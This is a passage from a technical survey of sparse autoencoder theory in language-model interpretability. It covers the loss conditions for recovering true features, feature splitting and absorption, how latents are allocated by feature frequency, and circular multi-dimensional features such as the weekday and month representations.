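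Rarity therefore makes the true dictionary one of the best-fitting dictionaries, but another criterion is needed to single it out. Sparsity can serve as that criterion because the diagonals require two latents where the true direction requires one.

### Reweighting the error

Cui and colleagues also proposed a change to the loss. Let r = f − z be the error in the feature values. With the true directions as latents, training measures ‖Wr‖², although the quantity of interest is ‖r‖². The two differ by

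rᵀ(WᵀW − I)r

which depends on how much the directions overlap. In the first example, r = (0, 0.8, 0.8), so ‖r‖² is 1.28 while ‖Wr‖² is zero.

Their remedy multiplies each neuron's reconstruction error by its own weight, with smaller weights for neurons that mix more features. The amount of mixing is unknown, so they use variance as a stand-in. In the simulation, the reweighted SAE estimated the feature values better when features were frequent. On Pythia-160M, they scored each latent by how well a second language model could predict its activity from a written description of the latent. The average score over twelve layers rose by 3.8 percentage points.

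However, easier descriptions do not imply recovery. Weighting the errors also cannot restore lost information. In the first example, every neuron's error is already zero, so it stays zero under any weighting.

### What a sparsity penalty permits

Dorrell's analysis restores the penalty and removes the encoder. The objective is the average over inputs of

‖x − Vz − b‖² + 2λ(z_1 + … + z_m)

where z is nonnegative and the columns v_1, …, v_m of V have length 1. Each input gets whatever code z lowers the objective most, as if the SAE had a perfect encoder. Dorrell makes no assumption about how the data arose, so the results hold whether or not the sparse feature model is true.

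At a minimum, no small change to the dictionary can lower the objective. Dorrell derives what this implies for pairs of latents. Let θ be the angle between v_i and v_j, and let u_j be the activation z_j divided by its average over all inputs. Then

min u_j ≤ 1 − cos θ ≤ max u_j

where the minimum and maximum run only over inputs on which latent i is off. The full condition covers all latents together. For each latent i, the list of values 1 − cos θ_ij must be a weighted average of the lists (u_1, …, u_m) that occur while latent i is off:

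(1 − cos θ_i1, …, 1 − cos θ_im) ∈ conv{(u_1, …, u_m) : z_i = 0}

Here "conv" stands for the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of some points.

A small change to two latents explains the upper limit. For small ε, adding εv_i to v_j and subtracting εz_j from z_i leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The average of z_i falls by ε times the average of z_j. The new v_j is longer than 1, and rescaling it raises the average of z_j by ε cos θ times its original value. The net decrease is ε(1 − cos θ) times the original average of z_j.

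The trade would make z_i negative wherever latent j is on and latent i is off, which is not allowed. To prevent this, z_i has to rise on every input by ε times the largest value z_j takes while latent i is off. The bias b can cancel the effect of this rise on the reconstruction. The trade lowers the penalty unless the rise adds at least as much to the penalty as the trade otherwise removes. Dividing by the average of z_j gives the upper limit. The opposite trade gives the lower limit.

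Independent features pass easily. Suppose feature j is active on 1% of inputs, always with value 1. Its average is 0.01, so u_j ranges from 0 to 100 while feature i is off. Since 1 − cos θ is at most 2, the pair passes at every angle. Mutually exclusive categories at right angles, such as "mammal" and "fish", also pass if some inputs belong to none of them. If at least half of inputs belong to none, they pass whatever the angles between them.

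The condition also yields Dorrell's result, mentioned earlier, about a child feature that never occurs without its parent. Let latent i stand for "dog" and latent j for "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so u_j is zero and the condition becomes 1 − cos θ = 0, which holds only if the directions coincide. In the trade, z_i never needs to rise, so shifting activity from "dog" to "labrador" always lowers the loss.

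Dorrell checked the condition by training two-latent dictionaries on small datasets with various angles between the features. The latents noticeably mixed the features only where the condition failed.

Passing the conditions is weaker evidence than failing them, because they are necessary for a minimum but not sufficient. Also, because the upper limit is a maximum, a single input with a labrador and no dog can be enough for a pair to pass.

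### Splitting and absorption

Suppose the "dog" and "labrador" directions are at right angles and both features have value 1. With the true dictionary, reconstructing a labrador input takes two latents whose activations sum to 2. A single latent halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same input with an activation of 1.41. This reduces the L1 penalty, and it also helps when the number of active latents is limited, because it uses one latent instead of two.

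The SAE's width determines how it represents the other dogs. With enough latents, every breed can have its own, and the general "dog" latent disappears (feature splitting). With room for just one breed, the SAE can keep a "dog" latent for the other breeds, which is off for labradors (feature absorption). Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one category is "a dog of any other breed". In both cases, the new categories are mutually exclusive, so they can satisfy the condition that the hierarchy violated.

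Dorrell derives a similar condition for features that a dictionary leaves out. If an SAE has a "dog" latent but no labrador latent, this condition forces the "dog" direction to tilt towards the labrador direction, even if the true directions are at right angles.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* and proved that absorption lowers the loss when the specific feature never occurs without the general one. *looking for feature absorption automatically*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a minimal example with two features, "starts with S" and "is the word *short*". On the words *short* and *Sam*, the true features are active three times in total. If the "starts with S" latent is inactive on *short*, the total falls to two, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

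This conflicts with Tang and colleagues' account, which explains absorption as a partial minimum, a point where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss, though changing both might. On that view, absorption is a training failure. But their loss does not reward sparsity, so absorption has no advantage under it. When the loss does reward sparsity, an SAE that trains better should absorb more readily, as Chanin and colleagues' proof and Dorrell's condition both suggest.

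The tied weights in Cui and colleagues' model are another reason to expect little absorption. For the "dog" latent to be off for labradors, it needs an encoder direction such as w_dog − w_labrador while its decoder direction stays w_dog, but tied weights force the two directions to be the same. *Broken Latents*, a post about SAEs on small artificial datasets, reports that tying the weights removed absorption in a simple case, but that problematic patterns remained in tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google.

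### Unlimited width

Splitting continues past breeds. If two latents with different directions are active on an input, a single latent pointing straight from b to the reconstructed point would need less total activation, because the direct path is shorter than the two-step one. So if there is no penalty for adding latents, the objective favours a dictionary in which no input activates more than one latent.

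Dorrell shows that in this limit, each ray of data (a half-line starting at the bias b) gets its own latent. Inputs less than λ away from b get no latent. When λ is close to zero, b is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all inputs. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on cross-shaped data, and only four were ever active, one for each arm.

As a result, even independent features, which satisfy the pairwise condition, are no longer the best dictionary when there are spare latents. If two features each take only the values 0 and 1, the nonzero inputs lie on three rays from the origin: one for each feature alone and one for both together. A wide enough dictionary has a latent for the combination. If the values vary continuously, inputs with both features active fill a range of rays, and the number of latents can keep growing with the amount of data.

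A one-dimensional feature that is active on more than half of the inputs also splits into two latents. When data lie along one line and more than half of the inputs sit at the lowest value, the median is that value, and one latent covers the rest. Otherwise the median lies inside the data, and the best dictionary has two latents pointing in opposite directions.

### Which combinations of features attract a latent

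*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) studies the same failures through the residual, the part of x that the existing latents leave unexplained. Its model has nonnegative features, each along its own ray. It also assumes unlimited data, so any failure must come from the objective rather than from a small sample.

Suppose we add a latent with direction v to an autoencoder trained on Dorrell's objective, and let r be the residual on some input before the addition. The activation that minimizes the loss is r · v − λ, or zero if that is negative. When the latent is active, it lowers the loss by (r · v − λ)². The penalty therefore acts as a threshold, and the autoencoder gains from adding a latent along a direction if the residual's projection onto it exceeds λ by enough.

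With λ = 0.2 and two features at right angles, each with value 1 when active, a first latent along one feature's direction gains 0.64 on every input that contains that feature. A latent halfway between them gains 0.26 on an input with one feature and 1.47 on an input with both. If the two features occur alone equally often, the halfway direction gives the larger total gain once inputs with both features are about 15% as common as inputs with feature 1 alone. The first latent can therefore merge two features even when there is no hierarchy between them.

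Absorption happens in steps. In the earlier example of dogs and labradors, with the same numbers, the halfway direction now gives a larger gain than the "dog" direction once labradors are about 46% as common as all other dogs. After the SAE adds that latent, the residual on labrador inputs has length 0.2, which is too short to exceed the threshold in any direction. The next latent's gain therefore comes entirely from the other dogs, and it stays off for labradors.

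The paper also distinguishes merging and splitting, which are static properties of the objective, from absorption, which arises as earlier choices change the residual. Different early choices can lead to different dictionaries, which the paper suggests is one reason training runs differ. A real SAE adjusts all its latents at once, so a strict order of choices is an idealisation.

The same analysis distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering its activations, and in absorption each occurs without the other. If 30% of dog inputs are labradors, the "dog" latent points exactly along the true direction but is inactive on labradors, so its recall is 0.7 and its F1 is 0.82. The "labrador" latent is active on exactly the right inputs, with an F1 of 1, but its cosine similarity with the true labrador direction is only 0.71.

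Besides hierarchy, two features pointing in opposite directions can cause this failure, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes. Many recovery scores ignore the sign of the cosine, so a latent along w also counts as a match for the feature along −w. But when only the feature along −w is active, the latent's pre-activation is negative, so the latent stays off.

According to the ICML paper, direction recovery and activation recovery coincide under special conditions, such as when single features dominate the inputs on which a latent is active, or when the directions form a regular simplex. In a regular simplex, every pair of directions has the same negative cosine, as with the three directions at 120 degrees. Both conditions closely resemble the assumptions under which Cui and colleagues obtained recovery. An encoder with one ReLU per latent adds further error when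 it cannot reproduce the best rule for switching the latent on.

### Which conclusions survive a change of assumptions

| | Cui and colleagues | Dorrell | *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure towards sparsity | none beyond the ReLU | L1 penalty | threshold on the residual |
| Encoder | one tied matrix and a ReLU | best code for every input | best rule, with the one-ReLU case treated separately |
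| Features | independent, equally frequent | no assumption | nonnegative, one ray each |
| Type of result | a minimum for very rare features | conditions that every minimum meets | directions that the objective rewards |

The true dictionary does well under each analysis if nearly all inputs contain at most one active feature. In this case, the L1 penalty also removes the ambiguity seen with the diagonals, since any code that leaves the feature's own ray has a larger penalty. If b is zero, extra width does no harm either, because the data then contain only as many rays as there are features.

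Two of Cui and colleagues' conclusions depend on their assumptions. In their solution spare latents stay at zero, but with a sparsity penalty spare latents become useful as soon as features occur together. Rarity is enough to solve the problem only because they assume independent features, which almost never occur together when they are rare. A labrador is always a dog, however rare labradors are, so the labrador and dog features fail Dorrell's condition at any frequency.

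It is less certain that trained SAEs reach these minima. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on artificial data with 256 features, some of them in nested pairs. The paired features never merged as the theory predicts, even when every feature was in a pair. But the SAEs recovered only 0.42% of all possible matches between features and latents. They reconstructed the data nearly as well as possible, using codes about ten times denser than the true ones. These solutions are far from the sparse minimum the theory describes, so the runs are weak evidence against the theory and stronger evidence that ordinary training can fail to reach that minimum.

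## Feature frequency and limited width

Most of the results so far assume the SAE has enough latents for every feature. In practice nobody knows M, and it may be far larger than m, in which case the SAE has to leave features out. Which ones it keeps depends mainly on how often they are active.

### One latent per feature

Michaud and colleagues treat training as an allocation problem, in which the SAE divides m latents among the features so as to make the loss as small as possible. Their simplest case rests on these assumptions:

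- Every feature has one direction and takes the value 1 whenever it is active.
- All feature directions are at right angles, and there is no noise.
- Each latent is active only when one particular feature is, and its decoder direction lies along that feature.
- Training finds the best allocation.
- The weight λ of the sparsity penalty is below 1.

Because the directions are perpendicular, the squared error on an input is the sum of the errors on its active features, by Pythagoras's theorem. The penalty also splits up, since each latent belongs to one feature. An active feature without a latent costs 1, the squared length of the missing component. With a latent, it costs only the penalty, λ. A second latent for the same feature gains nothing. Averaged over inputs, the loss is

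L = λK + (1 − λ) · (the sum of p_i over features without a latent)

where K is the average number of active features. The formula holds even if some features tend to occur together, because averages add up whether or not the features are independent.

Suppose feature j has a latent and a more frequent feature i has none. Moving the latent from j to i lowers the loss by (1 − λ)(p_i − p_j). With m latents, the best allocation therefore gives one to each of the m most frequent features.

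Assuming that features are perpendicular is a severe restriction because it rules out superposition. The model can then cover at most 768 features in a 768-dimensional layer. Michaud and colleagues assume both perpendicular features and one feature per latent for convenience, while acknowledging that real features are not perpendicular and that absorption violates the second assumption.

### The loss curve

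The ordering holds for any set of frequencies. To predict how the loss falls with width, we also need the power law p_i = c · i^−(1+α), with α above zero and M much larger than m. The total frequency of the features left out is then approximately an integral:

p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … ≈ c · m^−α / α

The loss therefore falls towards λK, the penalty for representing every feature, and its excess over λK shrinks as m^−α, where m is the number of latents. With α = 0.5, halving that excess takes four times as many latents.

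Most of these features have little effect on reconstruction error. If the law with α = 0.5 holds from the first rank, an SAE with 1,000 latents leaves 2.4% of the squared length of the activations unexplained, and one with 100,000 latents leaves 0.24%, so the extra 99,000 features account for about two percentage points.

The law can't always hold from the first rank. No frequency can exceed 1, so if the law holds from the first rank with α = 0.5, the frequencies add up to at most 2.6. If 34 features are active on an average input, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, the frequencies of the most common features must fall more slowly with rank than the law implies.

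Measured loss curves have roughly the predicted shape. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes the law that Gao and colleagues fitted to SAEs trained on one layer of a GPT-4-series model, in which reconstruction error falls as a power of the width towards a floor. But both the exponent and the floor depend on L0, and extra width helps more when more latents are active. In the allocation model, the exponent depends only on the feature frequencies, and the reconstruction error goes to zero as m approaches M. One possible reason for the difference is that an SAE whose L0 is below K can't represent every active feature, however wide it is.

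A power-law curve is also weak evidence for the ordering. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) applies the same sum to a network's own loss. If the network represents only its most frequent features, the loss is the total frequency of the rest, so it follows a power law if the frequencies do. But under strong superposition, the loss was close to a power law whatever the frequencies were.

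The argument predates its use for SAEs. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explained the loss curves of language models by supposing that networks learn discrete pieces of knowledge and skill, starting with the most often useful.

Researchers also observed this ordering by frequency in an early study from 2024, in which they trained SAEs of three sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet and looked for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Concepts common in the training text usually had their own latent, rare ones usually did not, and larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. In the allocation model, the rarest feature with a latent has frequency c · m^−(1+α), so a threshold near 1/m would correspond to α close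 to zero. This comparison is rough because the researchers counted words, and a word's frequency may differ from a feature's.

### When frequency is not enough

If features differ in size, the order in which they get latents depends on both size and frequency. Without a penalty, giving a latent to a feature with frequency p_i and value a reduces the average squared error by p_i · a². A feature that is half as frequent as another but twice as large therefore gets its latent first. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) divided artificial features into a strong half and a weak half, which differed either in frequency or in a quantity called the cut-off level. The SAEs learned the weak half less reliably with both of the training methods it compared.

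The relevant frequency is the one in the SAE's training data, so different data can change which features the SAE learns. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs on medical text alone and obtained more specific medical latents than those in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on general text. The allocation model predicts this result. The paper also concludes from the small reconstruction error that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. This doesn't follow, because missing a long tail of rare features would add very little error.

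The rule that each latent serves one feature matters most when latents are scarce. Suppose two perpendicular features, with frequencies p_1 > p_2, have only one latent between them. Both have value 1 when active, and they are active together on a fraction q of inputs. With no penalty and no biases, the direction with the lowest squared error leans from w_1 towards w_2 by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2q / (p_1 − p_2)

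If the features are independent, with frequencies of 1% and 0.5%, θ is about half a degree and the latent is almost pure. If feature 2 is instead a child of feature 1, q is 0.5% and θ is 32 degrees. The cosine similarity with w_1 is then 0.85, below the usual cut-off of 0.9.

For equally frequent features, any overlap gives θ = 45 degrees. Unequal frequencies therefore help keep a narrow SAE's latents pure, as does a sparsity penalty. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested the equal-frequency case with 500 to 5,000 independent features, each active on 20% of inputs. SAEs with far fewer latents than features did not reliably resolve pairs of features, and scores rose sharply once the number of latents was about equal to the number of features. Either mixed or missing latents could explain this, since an SAE with pure latents for half the features would have latents for both members of only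 about a quarter of the pairs.

Even when an SAE has a latent for a feature, the latent may not respond to it reliably. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) measured this sensitivity in SAEs trained on GPT-2. As the width grew from 3,072 to 12,288, sensitivity fell from 0.65 to 0.585 for rare features, but only from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones. A shortage of examples is not an obvious explanation, because the rare-feature score at the smaller width was higher after 200,000 training tokens (0.80) than after 10 million. The number of active latents per input also grew with the width, so the fall cannot be attributed to width alone.

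### A guarantee for overlapping directions

Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle, which does not require feature directions to be at right angles or latents to be assigned to features in advance. It compares dictionaries with m directions that use at most K of them on any input, where K is the true number of active features. The code must be nonnegative, and both the true and the learned dictionary must satisfy the isometry condition from their uniqueness theorem, with the same constant γ. The learned dictionary's average squared error must also be within a constant factor C_0 of the lowest possible.

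Write T(m) for the total frequency of all features beyond rank m. Theorem 2 states that for any target η below 1 there is a constant C such that the learned dictionary recovers every feature with

p_i ≥ C · T(m)

Here a feature is recovered if a single latent has cosine similarity above η with the feature's direction and, with a suitable threshold on the latent's activation, an F1 score above η. The constant depends on K, γ, η and the data, but not on m or M.

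The data must also be "regular", which means meeting three requirements. First, exactly K features must be active on every input, a simplification that shortens the proof. Second, whenever feature i is active, any other feature j must be inactive with probability at least some fixed ρ > 0. This excludes features that always occur together, as well as parent and child features, where the child is active only when the parent is. Third, for any set of active features, the joint probability density of their values must stay between two positive constants over all combinations of values from 0 to 1.

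Under the power law, T(m) is about c · m^−α/α, so the condition becomes

i ≤ (α/C)^(1/(1+α)) · m^(α/(1+α))

The number of guaranteed features therefore grows as m^(α/(1+α)). (Peng and colleagues write the frequency law as i^−α, so their exponent is one larger than the α used here.) For α = 0.5 and a width of m = 131,072, this is m^(1/3), or about 50 features, ignoring constant factors. Guaranteeing ten times as many features would require increasing the width by a factor of a thousand.

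| α | Extra width needed to halve the error in the allocation model | Features guaranteed by Theorem 2 at m = 131,072, before constants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 51 |
| 1 | 2 times | 362 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2,580 |

The guarantee needs α above zero because otherwise the rare features together outweigh the common ones. At α = 0, T(m) is about c · ln(M/m). With ten times as many features as latents, this is about 2.3c, which exceeds the frequency c of the most common feature, so even that feature fails the condition for any C of 1 or more. Widening the SAE helps only when m gets close to M. Taken at face value, the latent frequencies Michaud and colleagues measured in real SAEs decline too slowly for α to be positive.

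For K = 8, the formulas in the proof give a C above 10^190, even when every other quantity takes its most favourable value. With C this large, the theorem covers no feature at any practical width unless m reaches M. It still shows the rate of growth and that a single constant works for all m and M.

Frequent features found by a narrow SAE should therefore reappear in every wider one, and SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are frequent in both datasets. Peng and colleagues tested both predictions on real embedding models.

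### How the proof works

The proof first bounds the learned dictionary's error. A dictionary of the m most frequent true features is allowed and has average squared error at most K · T(m), so the learned dictionary's error is at most C_0 · K · T(m). When T(m) is small, the learned dictionary must therefore reconstruct most inputs well.

Let S be a set of K features, and suppose the average error is very small on inputs where exactly these features are active. The central lemma shows that some K latents span nearly the same subspace as the features in S. This isn't obvious, because the dictionary could use different sets of latents in different parts of the features' subspace, and the number of possible sets grows with m.

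The isometry condition limits this patchwork because it implies that nearby activation vectors must have nearby codes. The argument starts with a small ball of activation vectors in the subspace of S. Some vector in the ball requires a clearly active latent, and that latent stays active throughout a smaller ball around the vector. Some vector in the smaller ball lies outside the span of the latents found so far, so it requires another one. After K steps, the code has reached its limit of K active latents, and the same K latents reconstruct every vector in a tiny remaining ball. Their span must therefore lie close to the subspace of S. The final constant is so extreme because the balls shrink at every step.

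The last step is to separate the individual features. If p_i is large enough compared with the total error, the badly reconstructed sets are too rare to account for every input on which i is active and j is not. So for each other feature j, some well-reconstructed set contains i but not j, and i is the only feature common to all the well-reconstructed sets that contain it. The matching sets of latents also have exactly one latent in common, and its direction is close to w_i. This latent belongs to the matching set only when i is active, which also gives activation recovery.

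### Why the two numbers differ so much

| | Allocation model | Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Angles between directions | all right angles | overlaps allowed, within the isometry condition |
| Feature values when active | always 1 | must vary freely between 0 and 1 |
| Features per input | any number | exactly K, and none that always accompanies another |
| Latents | one feature each, by assumption | at most K active, within the isometry condition |
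| Loss | the lowest possible | within a constant factor of the lowest |
| Features found for α = 0.5, m = 131,072 | 131,072 | about 50, before constants |

The theorem makes weaker assumptions than the allocation model about the angles and about what each latent does, which are the assumptions that matter most. However, the theorem requires values to vary, and the allocation model fixes them.

Much of the gap comes from the tolerance in the loss. Suppose that an SAE in the allocation model reaches a reconstruction error of 2T(m) instead of the minimum, T(m). It could have missed any single feature with a frequency below about T(m), which is the theorem's condition with C = 1. For α = 0.5 and m = 131,072, only the 32 most frequent features would be certain to have a latent. The SAE must still have found at least m/4 features, or about 33,000, because finding fewer would push the error above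 2T(m), but the error limit doesn't determine which features it found beyond those 32.

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with eight features active per input. The SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the bound guarantees. The theorem uses only the fact that the loss is low, and they suggest that a stronger one would have to use the structure of the best dictionaries.

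### Parents and children

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to a simple hierarchy. The features form families, each with one parent and two children. On every input, a fixed number of families are active, and each active family contributes its parent and exactly one child. Each child must have some minimum probability of being chosen, no family may always accompany another, and the values must vary as before. Let p_i now be the frequency of family i's parent. The dictionary recovers the activations of all three members of family i if p_i is at least a constant times the total frequency of the families beyond rank ⌊m/3⌋. The guarantee does not cover directions, because the data do not determine a child's direction.

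The proof again uses intersections of sets. The well-reconstructed sets that contain a parent share only that parent, which identifies one latent. Those that contain a particular child share that child and its parent, which identifies a second latent, this one for the child.

This differs from Dorrell's result that a parent and its child can't both remain at an L1 optimum because the objectives are different. Theorem 3 uses squared error with a fixed limit on active latents, so using one latent where the limit allows two does not reduce the loss.

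Peng and colleagues use the features "pet", "cat" and "dog" to illustrate what may happen at intermediate widths. Suppose the features' directions are perpendicular and every active feature has value 1.

| Latents for the family | Their directions | Squared error per input | A latent active for every pet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mostly "pet", with some "cat" and "dog" | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | "pet" plus "cat"; "pet" plus "dog" | 0 | no |
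| 3 | "pet"; "cat"; "dog" | 0 | yes |

On this account, the general latent disappears as the SAE grows and later returns. It returns only if parent and child values vary separately. With these fixed values, two latents already reconstruct every input exactly, with only one active at a time, so nothing brings the general latent back. When the values vary separately, inputs with a cat fill part of one plane, inputs with a dog fill part of another, and the two planes meet only along the "pet" direction. Three latents can cover both planes only if one of them lies along that direction.

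Two separate pairs of latents could cover the planes without a "pet" latent. The isometry condition rules this out because the four directions lie in three dimensions and so cannot be linearly independent. Standard SAE training doesn't impose this condition, so a wide SAE may keep splitting families that would stay whole under Theorem 3.

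## Features that fill more than one dimension

An SAE can represent each feature with one latent only if every feature is a single direction. A feature whose subspace dimension d_i is greater than one can take up anywhere from several latents to several thousand, which leaves fewer for rarer features.

When such a feature is active, its coordinates f_i range over a set of points in the subspace. If the points form a smooth curve or surface, researchers call the set a feature manifold. The manifold can have fewer dimensions than the subspace. For example, a circle is a one-dimensional curve but needs a plane to contain it, so d_i is 2.

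### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues searched for multi-dimensional features in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE latents whose decoder directions had high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week appeared in calendar order around a circle in the plot for one group. The months and the years of the 20th century also appeared in order around circles, each in the plot for a separate group. In Mistral 7B, the days and months formed circles too.

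They scored each group on two properties that an irreducible feature should have. Its coordinates should depend on each other no matter how the axes are rotated, and no thin band around a line should contain a large share of its points. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the combined score. They found few other interpretable groups, and they did not settle whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

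The circles also affect the models' answers. Mistral 7B correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B completed 29. On 144 similar prompts about months, they got 125 and 143 right. Engels and colleagues moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of that token's activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 day problems right, so a circle alone does not show that a model can calculate with it.

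### Could one-dimensional features form the circle?

If activations for the days of the week form a circle, the circle could be one two-dimensional feature or seven one-dimensional features whose directions lie around it. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that the second is possible. They trained a small autoencoder to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. Each true feature is the presence of one word, so every feature is one-dimensional. When the autoencoder had 1,000 hidden dimensions, the directions for the twelve months still formed a circle in calendar order.

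The directions for the months form a circle because the months' occurrences in text are correlated. January appears in the same passage as February or December more often than it does with August, so interference between overlapping directions for neighbouring months helps the reconstruction. The circle also depends on limited space in the hidden layer. As Prieto and colleagues enlarged that layer, the month directions became perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

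*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle mathematically for word embeddings. If how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them, then the principal components of the month vectors are sines and cosines of the month's position in the year. The components with a period of one year form the circle, and those with shorter periods add smaller oscillations in further dimensions.

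Because of the ripples, d_i can be well above 2 even for a simple loop. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the time gap, then by the formula, the plane of the circle contains at most 6/π², or 61%, of the variance of a long cycle.

Karkada and colleagues also deleted all the co-occurrence counts between months, and the months still formed a circle. A large part of the vocabulary, including words such as "ski" and "beach", varies with the time of year, so the circle can come from the months' correlations with these other words.

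Features can also form such shapes without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations for the network to copy. The network still learned a map, from which a linear readout predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the two coordinate directions, and to 22% when they removed only those two. They call such features value-coding, because the network uses a continuous quantity, and contrast them with presence-coding features, which only indicate whether something is there.

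Whether the weekday circle is value-coding depends on whether the positions between two days mean anything. Engels and colleagues saw nothing between adjacent days in their plots, but they did find that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more thoroughly, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B:

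- **Steering.** They moved the layer-2 activation around the circle in equal steps. The model's later activations and output changed little near each day and quickly in between, like a staircase with seven steps.
- **Time of day.** Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.
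- **Uncertainty.** Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the activation towards the centre along one day's spoke, and not around the circle.
- **Ordinary text.** In 32,799 web excerpts, the days formed seven separate clusters once the researchers had subtracted the shift that each context gives to all seven days.

Other researchers had found that steering around the circle changes the output smoothly. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this only when steering at a late layer, where little computation remains before the output. They caution that low sensitivity to steering is an imperfect sign of a discrete state, and that a concept with seven names is especially likely to look discrete.

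Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 in base 10 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around the circle. This is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, which show that the model reads the starting day or month from the circle, but do not show that it adds by rotation.

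These results weaken the best-known example of a multi-dimensional feature. Seven spokes fit the sparse feature model with d_i = 1. Each day is an ordinary feature, no two are usually active together, and their directions lie in one plane. The spokes may also fail the formal test for irreducibility, since a line along one spoke contains about a seventh of the points. An SAE with one latent per day would then be correct, whereas if the circle were continuous, each of those latents would cover only a patch of it. Continuous quantities such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues left for future work, are a better place to look for features that cannot be split.

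### How tiling could use up the latents

Michaud and colleagues asked what would happen to SAEs if many features were continuous. They kept the other assumptions of their allocation model but let the loss on a feature fall gradually. With n latents, the loss on an active feature is now

L(n) = n^−β

A small β means that each extra latent helps only a little, but that the gains continue for a long time. The SAE divides its m latents so as to minimize

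p_1 · n_1^−β + p_2 · n_2^−β + …, where n_1 + n_2 + … = m

At the best division, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, so the marginal gain β · p_i · n_i^−(1+β) is the same for every feature that has latents. Solving for n_i gives

n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

Let D be the rank of the last feature found, which gets about one latent. The feature of rank i then gets n_i ≈ (D/i)^γ latents, and these counts must sum to m, the total number of latents. How D grows with m depends on whether γ is below or above 1.

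| | β above α (γ below 1) | α above β (γ above 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Where most latents go | the many rarer features | a few very common features |
| Features found, D | about m · (β − α)/(1 + β) | proportional to m^((1+β)/(1+α)) |
| Total loss | proportional to m^−α | proportional to m^−β |

When β exceeds α, the number of features an SAE finds grows in proportion to its width. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, it finds about one feature for every four latents.

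With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 1.05/1.5 = 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. The most common feature gets about a third of all latents, and the ten most common together get about 70%. An SAE with a million latents finds roughly 7,500 features, and one with 100 million finds roughly 190,000.

The loss curve does not clearly show whether the SAE is tiling, because its exponent is the smaller of α and β. A measured exponent of 0.05 could result from tiling or from feature frequencies that fall slowly.

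A single manifold is enough to cause the problem. In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues let only the most common feature be a manifold and gave every other feature a single direction. With 100 million latents, the simulated SAE found only 3 million features, so about 97% of the latents went to one feature. The marginal gains explain the figure. For β = 0.05, the SAE stops adding one-dimensional features at the rank j where

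j^−1.5 = 0.05 · n_1^−1.05

which gives about 2.9 million when n_1 is 97 million.

### Which shapes absorb latents

The simulation assumes a value for β. To see what real training produces, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data containing one feature at a time, using a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty.

On points spread around a circle, the SAEs tiled the circle, with each latent active on one arc. The arcs became shorter as the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. Tiling lowers the sparsity penalty, as in Dorrell's analysis of unlimited width. With the four axis latents from the earlier plane example, the activations sum to 4/π, or about 1.27, on average. Adding latents moves the sum towards 1, its value when a single latent points directly at the data point.

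Higher-dimensional spheres leave more room for improvement. For a sphere in eight dimensions, latents along the axes have activations that sum to 2.33 on average, and covering the surface takes far more patches. On hollow spheres of dimension 6 to 8, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05, the same value that made the allocation model so wasteful.

When the points also varied in their distance from the origin, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about 2d_i latents. The SAEs had apparently learned a set of axes for the subspace, with two latents per axis because a latent's activation cannot be negative. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way.

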